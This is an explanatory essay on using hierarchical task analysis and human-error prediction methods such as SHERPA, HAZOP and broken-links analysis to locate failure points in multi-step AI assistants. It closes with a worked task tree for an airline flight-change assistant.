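# Using hierarchical task analysis to locate failure points in multi-step AI assistants

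## What hierarchical task analysis is and what it would be applied to

Hierarchical task analysis (HTA) is a method for finding where a task can fail. An analyst splits the task's goal into subgoals, splits those in turn, and examines each for ways it could go wrong. The method comes from human factors, the applied study of how people work with machines and procedures. Researchers at the University of Hull developed it in the 1960s, at first to train operators in steelworks and petrochemical plants. *Hierarchical task analysis* (Stanton, 2006) lists interface design, workload assessment and error prediction among its later uses.

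A newer candidate for the method is the multi-step assistant, a conversational AI system that pursues a user's goal over several turns, using tools or other agents. These assistants fail often, and the usual quality measure, the share of tasks completed, does not show where. Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026), in *ToolTurns*, ran nine language models through 2,620 conversations, each with an incomplete opening request and two follow-ups. The best agent resolved 69.6% of the individual requests but completed only 39.8% of the conversations. The models were not the newest, so these rates are probably out of date, but the gap between them is informative. If the three requests in a conversation failed independently, a 69.6% success rate would give about 34% complete conversations (0.696 cubed). The actual figure is somewhat higher, so failures must cluster in the same conversations. Some conversations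 may be hard throughout, or one early mistake may spoil what comes after, but the two percentages cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond End-to-End Success* that a failure rate mixes runs in which the agent never reached the step of interest with runs in which it reached the step and failed. For example, an agent that never found a piece of information has not shown that it forgets things. Telling the two cases apart means reading the trace, the recorded sequence of an agent's messages, tool calls and results, which is slow. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that a trace can hold dozens or hundreds of steps, while a single early decision causes the failure. An early error, such as splitting the task up wrongly, may also stay hidden until later steps fail, according to *Seeing the Whole Elephant*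 (2026). HTA would start from the task before anything has gone wrong, whereas reading traces only works after a failure.

### Why the method begins with goals

Before HTA, the standard way to analyse a job was time-and-motion study, in which an observer recorded a worker's movements and looked for waste. This suited routine manual work, where the actions barely vary. *Hierarchical Task Analysis* (Annett, 2003) describes how the method fell short in the 1950s, when automation reduced physical effort and increased the mental effort of monitoring and controlling machinery. A record of movements misses this mental work, which may be the hardest part of an operator's job.

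Hierarchical task analysis (HTA) begins with the goal of the work. In complex tasks, people reach the same goal in different ways depending on circumstances, so a list of their actions can mislead. A goal here is a state that someone can check, such as the customer having paid or the vessel being at the right temperature. The same reasoning applies well to language models, since an agent may call its tools in different orders when handling the same request.

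The case for splitting goals into subgoals is partly statistical. Annett traces it to Alphonse Chapanis, who in 1951 described the performance of a human-machine system by how far its output strays from the intended output. If the errors of the components are uncorrelated, their variances add:

σ²(total) = σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²

If two components have typical errors (standard deviations) of 4 and 1, the total variance is 17 and the typical error for the whole system is about 4.1. Halving the larger component's error reduces the total to about 2.2, while halving the smaller one's reduces it only to about 4.0. Most of the gain comes from finding the few largest sources of error, and working down through subgoals is an efficient way to search for them. This calculation assumes that the errors are uncorrelated, and the bunched failures in *ToolTurns* give some reason to doubt that for assistants.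 For example, a date misread in the first turn can corrupt every later search.

### Operations, plans and the task tree

The unit of HTA is the operation, which consists of a goal, the input that activates it, the action taken, and the feedback that shows success. Annett illustrates this with a carpenter hammering a nail, an example from a 1960 theory of behaviour as nested feedback loops. The carpenter looks at the nail, hits it if it sticks up, looks again, and stops when it is flush with the wood.

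A fuller example in the same chapter, which comes from a 2001 book by Andrew Shepherd, is a supermarket checkout. The top goal, numbered 0, is to run the checkout. Below it are five operations: preparing the till, serving customers, closing the till, cleaning the conveyor and calling on the supervisor. Each extra digit marks one level further down, as in this part of the branch for pricing goods:

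- 0 Run the checkout
  - 2 Serve customers
    - 2.5 Price the goods
      - 2.5.3 Enter the price of an item
        - 2.5.3.1 Weigh it
        - 2.5.3.3 Scan the bar code
        - 2.5.3.5 Type the price by hand

The numbered hierarchy is called the task tree, and an operation the analyst does not split further is called a bottom-level step. The operations under a goal should not overlap, and together they should cover the whole goal.

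Each goal has a plan, the rule for when and in what order the operator carries out the subgoals beneath it. The subgoals' numbers do not give this order. The most common plan is a fixed sequence. Another type is a selective rule, such as when a cashier entering a price checks whether the goods are loose, whether the bar code is missing and whether it fails to scan, to choose the method. Some plans require parallel operations. For example, a warship's anti-submarine team must keep scanning for new threats while classifying those it has already found. Huddlestone and Stanton (2016), in *New graphical and text-based notations for representing task decomposition hierarchies*, stress that a plan also covers the conditions that start and end an operation.

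Plans matter because different types fail in different ways. Annett associates long sequences with forgotten steps, selective rules with choosing the wrong rule or applying the right one to the wrong object, and parallel work with distraction and overload. He was describing people, and whether a language model shares these weaknesses is an empirical question.

Shepherd's notes beside the checkout tree show the kind of problem the method can reveal. Next to the step for calling the supervisor, he wrote that supervisors are not always at their desks and that someone should review how cashiers reach them. Next to the step for offering help with packing, he noted that some cashiers are not good at asking. Both findings are simple, but timing the cashiers' work would not have revealed them.

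### When to stop

An analyst could keep splitting operations indefinitely, so HTA needs a stop rule. The usual rule is to stop when the probability of failure multiplied by the cost of failure (p × c) is acceptably low. Annett credits this rule to a 1967 paper he wrote with K. D. Duncan.

Some invented figures show how the rule works. Suppose a cashier mis-scans one item in 500, at an average cost of £2. The expected loss is 0.4 pence an item, which is too small to justify breaking the scan down into arm movements. Suppose the same cashier accepts a stolen card once in 10,000 payments, at a cost of £500. This failure is rarer, but the expected loss is 5 pence a payment, so the step may well be worth breaking down further. The rule helps analysts concentrate on the parts of the task that matter most. Its weakness is that they often have no records and must estimate both the probability and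 the cost of a failure.

The probability also depends on who does the work. Annett points out that an analysis for training complete novices may need much more detail than one for checking a redesigned procedure for experienced staff. With an AI assistant, the "operator" changes whenever the developer installs a new model, and the effect can be large. On a multi-stage security task, Shao and colleagues gave agents a hint that cleared up a confusion between two kinds of network service. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 95.4% of runs reached a critical step, against 65.5% when the agents received an uninformative message of the same length. With the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, the same hint had the opposite effect. An analyst who stopped breaking down a step because one model handled it reliably would have to re-examine that step when the model changed.

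### The seven steps

Annett sets out the whole procedure in seven steps:

1. Fix the purpose, for example assessing errors, designing a new system or planning a training course.
2. Agree with designers, managers and operators on the goals and on how to measure success.
3. Choose sources of information, such as observation, expert interviews, manuals, accident records and simulations.
4. Draft the task tree, with an input, action and feedback for each operation, and ask what might happen as well as what should.
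5. Take the draft back to the people consulted and correct it until it holds up.
6. Pick out the operations that fail the p × c test or have other worrying features, such as a heavy dependence on teamwork.
7. Form hypotheses about the causes of failure and possible remedies, and test them where possible.

Different parties may want subtly different things, which can make it hard to agree on goals. A shop's AI assistant, for example, might exist to get customers their refunds or to talk them into an exchange, and the two purposes produce different trees. Annett warns that if the parties cannot state their goals in terms of objective evidence, the validity of the entire analysis is in doubt.

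The method's main limitation becomes clear at the seventh step. As Annett says, HTA supplies neither diagnostic categories nor remedies; those depend on the analyst's inclinations and technical skill. A task tree shows where to look for problems but doesn't list the kinds of problems to look for, so later researchers added lists of error modes, general ways in which a step can go wrong, in techniques such as SHERPA (the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach).

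### An AI assistant as the operator

Annett writes that the concept of an operation applies equally to human and machine operators. He adds that HTA describes only the task, so an analyst needs something more to represent the work environment and the abilities of the person or machine doing the work.

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes an AI agent as having three basic components: a language model that does the reasoning, tools (outside functions it can use to fetch data or take action), and instructions. At each step, the agents that Gholami and colleagues tested could call a tool, send the user a message, or finish with an answer. Customer service work consists of jobs such as searching, booking, modifying and cancelling. *T1-Bench* (2026), a test built around such jobs, also requires agents to follow each business's policies.

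All this fits the form of an operation fairly easily. The input is a user's message or a tool's result, the action is usually a tool call, and the feedback is evidence that the booking now exists. Feedback probably deserves the most attention. Annett thought analysts commonly underestimate feedback problems, partly because they describe tasks as "do x" when they should write "achieve state x". *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) observes that an ordinary program typically raises an error where it fails, whereas an agent can fail silently and carry on to a wrong or unsafe result. A tree that records "submit the booking" as an action, with no test of whether the booking exists, would omit that failure.

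An information need is what an agent must know to carry out a step, including which source the information must come from and how recent it must be. In the *ToolTurns* test, one user asks when the "big game" is, meaning a Los Angeles Lakers game in October, but mentions neither the team nor the month. The agent has 48 tool functions and cannot choose sensibly among them until it asks for the sport, the team and the dates, which only the user can provide. The time of the game should come from a current schedule, because the model's training data may be out of date.

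A handoff is a point where work, information or responsibility passes between user, assistant, tool, another agent or human staff. Developers often use the word more narrowly. In OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs*, it means that a specialist agent takes over the conversation, and the first design choice is which agent is responsible for the final answer to the user. By default the specialist receives the entire conversation history, but developers can filter it. Filtering may remove a condition the user stated at the start, while passing on the full history may carry over an earlier mistake.

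Handoffs to people are also difficult because the agent must first recognise that it needs one. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) draws on a scale of autonomy that separates agents able to complete well-defined subtasks from more advanced ones that also notice when a situation exceeds their competence and pass control to a human. The agents in that study sent email, ran commands and managed files, yet appeared to belong to the less advanced group. Like Shepherd's cashiers, an agent that does ask for help may find that the supervisor is away.

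### The alternative: red teaming

Red teaming is already a popular way for developers to look for failures. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) quotes a definition in which participants interact with a language model to help uncover incorrect or harmful behaviour. The paper also finds no consensus on the scope or structure of the exercise.

Red-teaming practice varies widely. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and 190 automated. Some instructions were little more than a request to make the AI behave badly, while others set out a detailed taxonomy of harms with criteria for each. The comparison with HTA concerns ad hoc prompt-based red teaming, in which testers probe a model with inputs they think up as they go, without first mapping the task. Other red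 teaming is more systematic. NIST, the US standards agency, officially defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a "structured testing effort", and *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) reports that red teamers aim to cover a system's entire "harm surface" and often organise their attacks by type of risk. However, a taxonomy of risks does not map the task. It can remind a tester to try for dangerous medical advice, but may not prompt anyone to check what happens when a refund request reaches the wrong department.

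The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists red teamers' ability to adapt to the particular system they are testing as a key advantage over fixed tests. The same report cautions that finding no risks does not show that the risks are low. A task tree at least records which steps somebody considered. No published trial appears to have compared HTA with red teaming on the same AI assistant, so the evidence on whether this record is worth having is indirect. That evidence has to show that a list of failures drawn from a task tree contains the failures that later occur. A long enough list would contain nearly all of them, so an evaluation should also measure the false alarms that someone must check and dismiss, and the hours of skilled work that go into the tree.

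## How a task tree becomes a list of possible failures

To turn a task tree into a list of possible failures, an analyst needs a set of typical errors and a procedure for checking each step against them. Human-factors researchers have published several such procedures since the 1980s, first for nuclear and chemical plants and later for cockpits and consumer products. The procedures rest on the assumption that an analyst can trace the failure of a whole task to an error in one of its parts.

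### Why splitting a task should expose its errors

Chapanis's sum of variances, which Annett uses to justify splitting goals, supports this assumption if the errors of different components are uncorrelated. For example, if three components have standard deviations of 4, 2 and 1, the total variance is 21. Halving the largest standard deviation cuts the total to 9, while halving the smallest cuts it only to 20.25.

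If the errors are correlated, each pair of components adds a further term:

σ²(total) = σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + 2ρ₁₂σ₁σ₂ + 2ρ₁₃σ₁σ₃ + 2ρ₂₃σ₂σ₃

Here ρ is the correlation between two components' errors, which runs from −1 to 1. If all three errors rise and fall together, every ρ is 1 and the total variance is (4 + 2 + 1)² = 49. Halving the smallest error then removes 6.75 units of variance, compared with 0.75 when the errors are uncorrelated, so a component that looked negligible may matter.

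Errors that occur together often have a common cause. An assistant that identifies the wrong customer will then retrieve the wrong order, quote the wrong balance and refund the wrong card. An analyst who looked at these steps separately would find three faults and might devise three remedies, even though the identification step caused all three.

Negative correlation is worse for the argument. Suppose a booking clerk adds half an hour to every connection because the published transfer times are too short. The clerk's error partly cancels the timetable's. If the timetable error has a standard deviation of 4, the clerk's has 2, the correlation between them is ρ = −1, and an unrelated third component has a variance of 1, the total variance is (4 − 2)² + 1 = 5. Halving the clerk's error would double the total variance to (4 − 1)² + 1 = 10. An analyst therefore has to know how the components affect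 one another before correcting any of them.

The calculation also treats error as a deviation that can be large or small, whereas many of an assistant's errors are all-or-nothing: the refund either goes to the right card or it doesn't. Suppose three steps fail independently 4%, 2% and 1% of the time, and any one failure spoils the task. The task then fails 6.9% of the time. Halving the largest failure rate reduces this to 4.9%, and halving the smallest reduces it to 6.4%. Halving the largest still helps most, but only about four times as much as halving the smallest, compared with sixteen times in the variance example. Splitting up the task is still a sensible way to search for failures, though it helps less than Chapanis's formula suggests.

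### SHERPA: trying each error on each step

D. E. Embrey published SHERPA in 1986 for process industries such as nuclear power and petrochemicals. *Human Factors Design Methods Review* (Salmon, Stanton and Walker, 2003) divides the procedure into eight steps, beginning with the HTA itself. The analyst then assigns each bottom-level step to one of five types, each with its own error modes. There are 24 modes in all. The examples in the table below come from *Human reliability analysis of bronchoscope-assisted percutaneous dilatational tracheostomy* (Lavelle, White and colleagues, 2020), which applies SHERPA to a procedure for placing a breathing tube through the neck.

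| Type of step | Example | Error modes |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Empty the patient's stomach tube | A1 too long or too short; A2 mistimed; A3 in the wrong direction; A4 too little or too much; A5 misaligned; A6 right operation on wrong object; A7 wrong operation on right object; A8 omitted; A9 incomplete; A10 wrong operation on wrong object |
| Retrieval | Find out whether the patient's spine needs protection | R1 information not obtained; R2 wrong information obtained; R3 retrieval incomplete |
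| Checking | Look for an allergy wristband | C1 omitted; C2 incomplete; C3 right check on wrong object; C4 wrong check on right object; C5 mistimed; C6 wrong check on wrong object |
| Selection | Choose alarm limits for the patient | S1 omitted; S2 wrong selection |
| Communication | Hand over to the bedside nurse | I1 information not communicated; I2 wrong information communicated; I3 communication incomplete |

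The analyst goes through the modes for that type of step and keeps the "credible" errors. Harris, Stanton and colleagues, in *Using SHERPA to Predict Design-Induced Error on the Flight Deck*, define a credible error as one that the analyst judges to be possible. Salmon and colleagues leave this judgement to an expert in the task. For each credible error, the analyst describes the form it would take and then records:

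- its consequence for the system
- any later step at which someone could put it right, or "none"
- its probability: low if nobody has known it to happen, medium if it has happened before, high if it happens often
- its criticality, meaning whether it would lead to a serious incident, which the analyst must define beforehand
- a remedy, which may be a change to equipment, training, procedures or the organisation.

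Salmon and colleagues illustrate the result with an analysis by Baber and Stanton of setting a video recorder to tape a programme. These are five of its entries:

| Step | Error | Consequence | Recovery | Probability | Critical? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 Check the clock | C1: omits the check | Clock may be wrong | None | Low | Yes | Set the clock automatically by radio |
| 3.2 Press "program" | A8: does not press it | Cannot proceed | Immediate | Low | No | Remove the step |
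| 4.1.1 Press "channel up" | A8: does not press it | Wrong channel | None | Medium | Yes | Enter the channel on a keypad |
| 4.4 Wait five seconds | A1: does not wait | Start time not set | Step 4.5 | Low | No | Remove the need to wait |
| 4.6 Set the finish time | I2: enters the wrong time | Wrong programme recorded | None | Low | Yes | Set the time on an analogue dial |

The recovery column is probably the most useful one for an AI assistant. Forgetting to press "program" does little harm, because the machine will not continue without it. It is more serious to forget to check the clock, because no later step would reveal the mistake before the user missed the programme.

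The full tree has 17 bottom-level steps. Trying every error mode for the types that Baber and Stanton assigned to these steps gives 144 combinations of step and error, and their table lists 21 of these as credible. Twelve of the 21 are omitted actions. Larger tasks produce many more combinations, and the same calculation for the 395 steps that Lavelle and colleagues identified gives 3,184. Harris and colleagues call SHERPA "somewhat repetitive and time consuming", which seems fair.

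The video recorder table also shows how much depends on the analyst. Baber and Stanton classed setting the finish time as communication, so they considered whether the user might enter the wrong time. An analyst who classed it as an action would find no mode that clearly fits a wrong value. The nearest are "too little or too much" and "wrong operation on right object". The table also includes failing to press the channel or day button but omits pressing it too many times, which would presumably also select the wrong channel or day. Mode A4 covers this error, but the table does not show whether the analysts judged it not credible or missed it.

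The probability and criticality ratings are rough. Instead of rating criticality as yes or no, Lavelle and colleagues scored it from 1 to 3, scored probability from 1 to 4, and multiplied the two to get a level of risk. This resembles the p × c stop rule, but the scores are only ranks. An error in the top probability band (above 1 in 50) is at least 20 times as likely as one in the bottom band (below 1 in 1,000), but its probability score is only four times as high. The product can roughly rank errors by priority, but it doesn't estimate expected loss.

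### Shorter lists, guidewords and questions

Other techniques use the same kind of tree with a different list. The Human Error Template (HET), which a research consortium developed for certifying airliner cockpits, does away with the five types of step. Instead, the analyst tries the same 12 modes on every bottom-level step:

- fail to execute
- execution incomplete
- executed in the wrong direction
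- wrong task executed
- task repeated
- executed on the wrong interface element
- executed too early
- executed too late
- executed too much
- executed too little
- misread information
- other.

The consortium derived these modes by comparing existing lists with case studies of pilot error and with a questionnaire about landing an Airbus A320. In an example from Salmon and colleagues, a pilot has to set a speed of 150 knots but turns the heading knob, so the aircraft changes course instead of slowing down. The analyst rates the likelihood and criticality of each error as low, medium or high. If both are high, that part of the interface fails certification; otherwise it passes. This rule is clear, but it lets part of an interface pass even when an error there could destroy the aircraft, if the error's likelihood is only medium.

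HET is quick. In a validation study, participants took an average of 62 minutes to analyse a tree with 32 bottom-level steps. They had 384 combinations of step and error mode to consider, or about ten seconds for each, so they can only have glanced at most of them.

HAZOP (hazard and operability study) began at the chemical company ICI in the late 1960s as a way to review plant designs. A team applies guidewords such as "more than" or "later than" to each part of the design and asks whether that deviation could happen, what would cause it and whether existing safeguards would be enough. In the human-error version, the team applies ten guidewords to the bottom-level steps of an HTA: not done, less than, more than, as well as, other than, repeated, sooner than, later than, mis-ordered, and part of. If the step is to check the airspeed, "mis-ordered" could mean that the pilot checks it only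 after moving the flaps. The guidewords are vaguer than SHERPA's modes and need a mixed team of operators, engineers and human-factors specialists to interpret them.

The Human Error Identification in Systems Tool (HEIST) uses questions instead. Its eight tables of questions cover detection, observation, identifying the state of the system, interpretation, evaluation, choosing a goal, choosing a procedure and carrying it out. One question about carrying out a procedure is whether the operator could lose their place or forget an item. Beside it, the table lists the resulting error, such as an omission, along with possible causes, such as an interruption, and remedies, such as a procedure with built-in checks. Seven of the eight tables concern what an operator notices, concludes or decides before acting, which SHERPA covers in little detail. However, Salmon and colleagues found many of the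 questions repetitive and the remedies too generic to be very useful.

The lists differ in ways that matter for assistants. SHERPA has no mode for doing a step twice, so an analyst using it might overlook a duplicate payment. HET includes "task repeated" but has no mode for errors in passing information to someone else. Only the HAZOP guidewords include "as well as", which covers doing the right thing and something extra, such as booking the requested hotel and also canceling an existing reservation.

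All these techniques concentrate on single steps, but an operator can carry out every step correctly in pursuit of the wrong goal. Barry Kirwan, who devised HEIST, tried to address this with a larger framework, HERA (Human Error and Recovery Assessment). Its analysts examine the goals and plans in the tree as well as the bottom-level steps. Goal errors include having no goal, the wrong goal, conflicting goals or too many goals. Plan errors include an incomplete plan, a failure to communicate it and a failure to end it. These seem very relevant to an assistant that must work out its own plan from a vague request. But when Salmon and colleagues wrote their review, nobody had applied HERA to a real system.

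Salmon and colleagues also note that error-prediction techniques provide little information about the device the operator is using. One exception is Task Analysis for Error Identification (TAFEI). The analyst maps the plans from an HTA onto a diagram of the device's possible states and looks for transitions that should not happen. For an assistant, this could mean checking whether a booking can go from "quoted" to "paid" without passing through "confirmed by the customer".

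### Finding out what each step needs to know

SHERPA's retrieval modes prompt an analyst to consider whether an operator might get the wrong information, but they do not help the analyst establish what the right information is. *Using task analysis for information requirements specification* (Ormerod and Shepherd, 2004) describes a method for doing so, called the Sub-Goal Template.

The analyst first splits the task as in any HTA, but stops at steps that do not depend on particular equipment. The analyst then matches each step to a template for that kind of task. The template lists the standard information requirements, and the analyst fills in the particulars. For example, a template for monitoring something might have blanks for the quantity to watch, the source of the current reading and the limits it should stay within. Ormerod and Shepherd illustrate the method with control systems for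 a simplified railway network. They intended clients and designers to use the result directly as a specification, or even as a tender document.

An analysis that stops before the choice of equipment should remain useful when the equipment changes. In *The role of task analysis in capturing requirements for interface design*, Richardson, Ormerod and Shepherd (1998) answer the complaint that task analysis only leads designers to rework what already exists. They argue that an analysis of goals leaves the implementation open. For example, an assistant still needs to know today's fare when the developer replaces one search tool with another, so that part of the analysis should still apply.

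The information an operator needs can also depend on which branch of a plan applies. For example, a customer's passport number may matter for an international flight but not a domestic one. In *Enhancing the usability of a task analysis method*, Ormerod, Richardson and Shepherd (1998) redesigned the method's notation for such contingent sequences and ran two experiments comparing notations.

The method was meant for designing displays, so it lists the information an operator needs rather than possible failures. An analyst can derive the failures by applying SHERPA's three retrieval modes to each information need: the agent does not obtain the fare, obtains the wrong fare, or obtains the fare without the baggage charge. SHERPA has no separate mode for outdated information, so yesterday's fare has to count as "wrong information obtained". This error is easy to overlook because the fare came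 from the right source. It is much easier to catch if the information need specifies how recent the fare must be.

### Finding out what passes between people

A numbered tree can make a team's task look like the work of one person. Annett and colleagues developed a variant, HTA for teams, that adds a description of the teamwork in each operation. They applied it to the operations room of a warship, where a team protects a valuable vessel such as a troopship from submarines. For each operation, the analysts wrote down the goal, a measure of success, the plan, and who has to tell whom what. They kept splitting the task until they reached operations that depended on communication or collaboration.

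One operation is the "chart check", in which the team finds out whether a suspected submarine is really a rock, a wreck or a pipeline. In Annett's table, the sonar operator passes the contact to the sonar director, who confers with the principal warfare officer. The warfare officer calls for a check, the officer of the watch plots the position, the radar teams look for returns on that bearing, and others look out for the object. Everyone then reports back. A conventional tree could reduce all this to a single step, "check the chart", which would hide half a dozen handoffs.

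Some of these exchanges exist to catch errors. When the warfare officer issues a situation report, the other team members compare it with their own information and point out anything wrong or missing. The analysis also covers who takes tactical command, which is the warfare officer of the ship that first detects a threat. An analyst could ask similar questions about an assistant, such as whether a specialist agent checks the summary it receives and which agent is in charge after a transfer.

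HTA for teams describes what should pass between people, but an analyst still has to work out what would happen if it did not. The "broken links" approach deals with this directly. Stanton and Harvey, in *Beyond human error taxonomies in assessment of risk in sociotechnical systems*, used it to study Royal Navy training in which Hawk jets fly low over the sea to imitate missiles attacking a frigate. They first drew three networks, based mainly on interviews with an expert:

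- a social network of seven agents, including the pilot, the frigate, the regulator and the sea, with 19 links
- a task network of ten tasks with 12 links
- an information network of 25 items, such as altitude and speed.

They then took each link between agents or tasks, listed the information that should pass along it, and asked what would happen if each item failed to arrive. They did not break the links in the information network, because they reasoned that information goes missing only when an agent or task fails to pass it on. They identified 137 risks from the 31 broken links and suggested a remedy for each.

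Sixteen of these risks are in the links between the pilot and the "duty holder", the officer accountable for risk to life, with eight in each direction. For example, if the pilot does not report near misses, the duty holder's assessment of the risk will be wrong. The expert said pilots differ in what they report because they have different ideas of what counts as a near miss.

The analysis also showed that a safety measure had created another risk. The Navy had raised the minimum height for these flights, which made the pilots safer. But when Stanton and Harvey examined the link between flying the aircraft and training the crew, they found that the higher flights no longer resembled a sea-skimming missile, so the frigate's crew were less prepared for a real attack. An analyst who studied only the pilot's task would probably have missed this.

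Stanton and Harvey present their approach as an alternative to lists of human errors, which they consider outdated. Their example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized in 1987 after leaving harbour with its bow doors open because nobody had told the bridge about them. *State of science evolving perspectives on human error* likewise concludes that the field must move beyond individual error to the failure of whole systems. The approach differs less from SHERPA than this suggests, because breaking a link amounts to applying SHERPA's mode I1, "information not communicated", to every connection in the system. The approach adds a map of those connections. Applying I2 and I3 to the same map would add the cases where the information arrives but is wrong or incomplete, which are likely to be common when one language model summarises a conversation for another.

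Stanton and Harvey broke one link at a time and left combinations to future research. Serious accidents usually involve several failures at once, but 31 links form 465 possible pairs and 137 risks form 9,316, so an analyst could not examine them all by hand.

### Two meanings of "systematic"

A diligent analyst can be sure of trying every error mode on a given list against every step of a given tree, but no procedure can guarantee finding every failure that will occur in practice. People who recommend these techniques often call them systematic, which can mean either kind of coverage.

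The two meanings are easy to confuse. Salmon and colleagues write that applying HAZOP guidewords systematically "ensures that all of the possible deviations are considered", but later in the same chapter they list a lack of comprehensiveness among the weaknesses of the human-error guidewords.

Bolton (2017), in *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior*, provides a mathematical basis for completeness over a task tree. Bolton uses a formal task model with exact conditions for when each activity may start, repeat and finish, and classifies errors by where behaviour departs from the model. The classification covers the observable forms of error on Erik Hollnagel's established list, such as swapping two neighbouring actions. It also covers what the psychologist James Reason called slips, where people know what to do but fail to do it because their attention lapses. The result is strong,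 but it assumes that the model describes the task correctly and that the operator knows how to perform it. The classification therefore excludes Reason's other category, mistakes, in which someone follows a bad plan or lacks the knowledge to form a good one. A language model can make such mistakes, so the second assumption is harder to defend for an assistant than for a trained pilot.

Even a complete table can therefore miss a real failure, because the tree may lack the step where it happens or the list may lack the right mode. Stanton and Harvey say that it is impossible to know whether an analysis is exhaustive, and sensible to assume that it is not. The analyst may also consider the right error and dismiss it. Salmon and colleagues report that different analysts often make different predictions for the same task, and that one analyst's predictions may vary from day to day. They suggest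 pooling several analysts' results, though this may also produce more false alarms.

Some of these gaps are easier to find than others. If the analyst recorded rejected errors as well as accepted ones, a reviewer can see at once that nobody tried "repeated" on the payment step. An error that belongs to no step and no mode leaves no empty cell in the table, so someone has to compare the predictions with errors that operators have actually made to estimate how many were missed this way.

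## A worked analysis of an airline booking assistant

Changing a flight is a convenient example because the task is familiar, its rules are strict, and researchers have published a policy and a set of tools for it. The policy comes from τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent serves a simulated customer. Its successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), keeps the airline domain. The agent can look up customers and their reservations, book, change or cancel flights, and transfer a customer to human staff.

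*Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) sets out four checks for a change of flight. Basic economy passengers cannot change flights. The origin, destination and trip type must stay the same. New flights must depart after the current time, which the test fixes at 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024. The updated list of flights must still include any that have already left. The agent must also get the customer's explicit agreement before changing anything.

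The illustrative task tree below is based on these rules, but adds a separate payment step, a final check of the reservation and a choice between staff teams. These additions and all the sums in pounds are invented.

### The tree and its plan

The top goal is a state, as Annett advises, so it covers the traveller's agreement and the fare rules as well as the change. The letter after each bottom-level step gives its SHERPA type: R for retrieval, C for checking, S for selection, I for communication and A for action.

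- 0 Traveller holds a changed booking that they agreed to and the rules allow
  - 1 Establish the request
    - 1.1 Learn who the traveller is and which booking they mean (I)
    - 1.2 Learn what they want changed, and on what conditions (I)
  - 2 Retrieve the booking and the rules
    - 2.1 Look up the traveller's profile (R)
    - 2.2 Look up the reservation (R)
    - 2.3 Find the rules that apply (R)
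  - 3 Check whether the fare allows the change
    - 3.1 Check the cabin class (C)
    - 3.2 Check the route and trip type (C)
  - 4 Choose an option
    - 4.1 Search for seats and fares (R)
    - 4.2 Choose flights to offer (S)
    - 4.3 Check that the new flights are in the future (C)
    - 4.4 Check that flights already flown stay on the list (C)
    - 4.5 Work out the price difference (A)
    - 4.6 Choose a payment method to propose (S)
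  - 5 Obtain consent
    - 5.1 Tell the traveller the flights, price and payment method (I)
    - 5.2 Get an explicit yes (I)
  - 6 Make the change
    - 6.1 Submit the new flights (A)
    - 6.2 Charge or refund the difference (A)
  - 7 Confirm the result
    - 7.1 Read the reservation back from the system (R)
    - 7.2 Tell the traveller what has changed (I)
  - 8 Pass the traveller to staff
    - 8.1 Choose the staff team (S)
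    - 8.2 Send a summary of the case (I)
    - 8.3 Transfer the conversation (A)

The plan for the top goal is:

- Do 1, 2 and 3 in order. If the fare allows the change, do 4, 5, 6 and 7. If it does not, do 8.
- If the traveller turns down the offer at 5.2, repeat 4 and 5 with their new conditions, or stop if they would rather keep the old booking.
- If the reservation at 7.1 differs from what the traveller agreed to, do 8.

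The plans lower down are fixed sequences, except that the assistant does 6.2 only after the tool has reported success at 6.1.

An analyst writing this plan must settle questions that the airline policy leaves open. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, audited the policy clause by clause. Under the policy, agents must transfer requests they cannot handle, but it is unclear whether these include requests the rules forbid. Customers must also pay any difference in fare, but the policy doesn't say what to do if they decline. In the plan above, forbidden requests go to staff, and a traveller who will not pay keeps the old booking. The analyst must also decide whether the assistant charges the card before or after changing the booking. If it charged the card first, a failed change would leave the traveller paying for nothing. If it changed the booking first, a failed charge would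 leave the airline with an unpaid ticket, which it can put right more easily.

Mia Li, one of the test's simulated customers, has a basic economy ticket to Los Angeles and wants to fly to San Francisco on the same day instead. If that is impossible, she wants the assistant to cancel and rebook. The change fails at 3.1 because of her fare, and would fail at 3.2 because of the new destination, so an assistant following the plan sends her to staff. But she bought the ticket 21 hours earlier and the policy allows cancellation within 24 hours, so the assistant could perhaps have cancelled it and booked another. The tree has no step for this because its top goal is a changed booking. If the goal were a flight that suits the traveller, cancelling and rebooking would be one of the subgoals.

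### What the assistant must know and pass on

One thing the assistant needs at 2.2 is the time of booking, which it must get from the reservation record. SASY's *Tau2 Airline Benchmark*, a software vendor's demonstration, includes a task in which the customer claims to have booked that morning, but the record shows a date 13 days earlier. At 4.1 the assistant needs the current fare from a live search. An analyst might decide that a fare more than ten minutes old no longer counts as current.

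The assistant must retain the traveller's conditions the longest, and only the traveller can supply them. It learns them at 1.2 and needs them again at 4.2, when it chooses flights, and at 8.2, when it briefs staff. In one task Cao examined, a customer with a basic economy ticket wants a different destination and will pay up to $100. According to the test's answer key, the agent should transfer this customer to staff. If the agent's summary leaves out the $100 limit, the member of staff must ask for it again or risk arranging something too expensive.

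### The 103 candidate failures

Multiplying the steps of each type by SHERPA's modes for that type gives the number of candidate failures:

| Type of step | Steps | Modes per step | Candidate failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Checking | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| Selection | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Communication | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Action | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 22 | | 103 |

The four actions account for 40 of the 103 possible errors, and the six communication steps for only 18. This difference reflects SHERPA's origins in plants where operators work valves and switches, and is little evidence of where an assistant is likely to fail. "Misaligned" means almost nothing for a tool call. "In the wrong direction" is more useful than it looks, since the assistant might refund the fare difference when it should charge it. The total also depends on how the analyst classifies the steps, and would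 rise to 106 if getting an explicit yes were counted as a check, as it could be.

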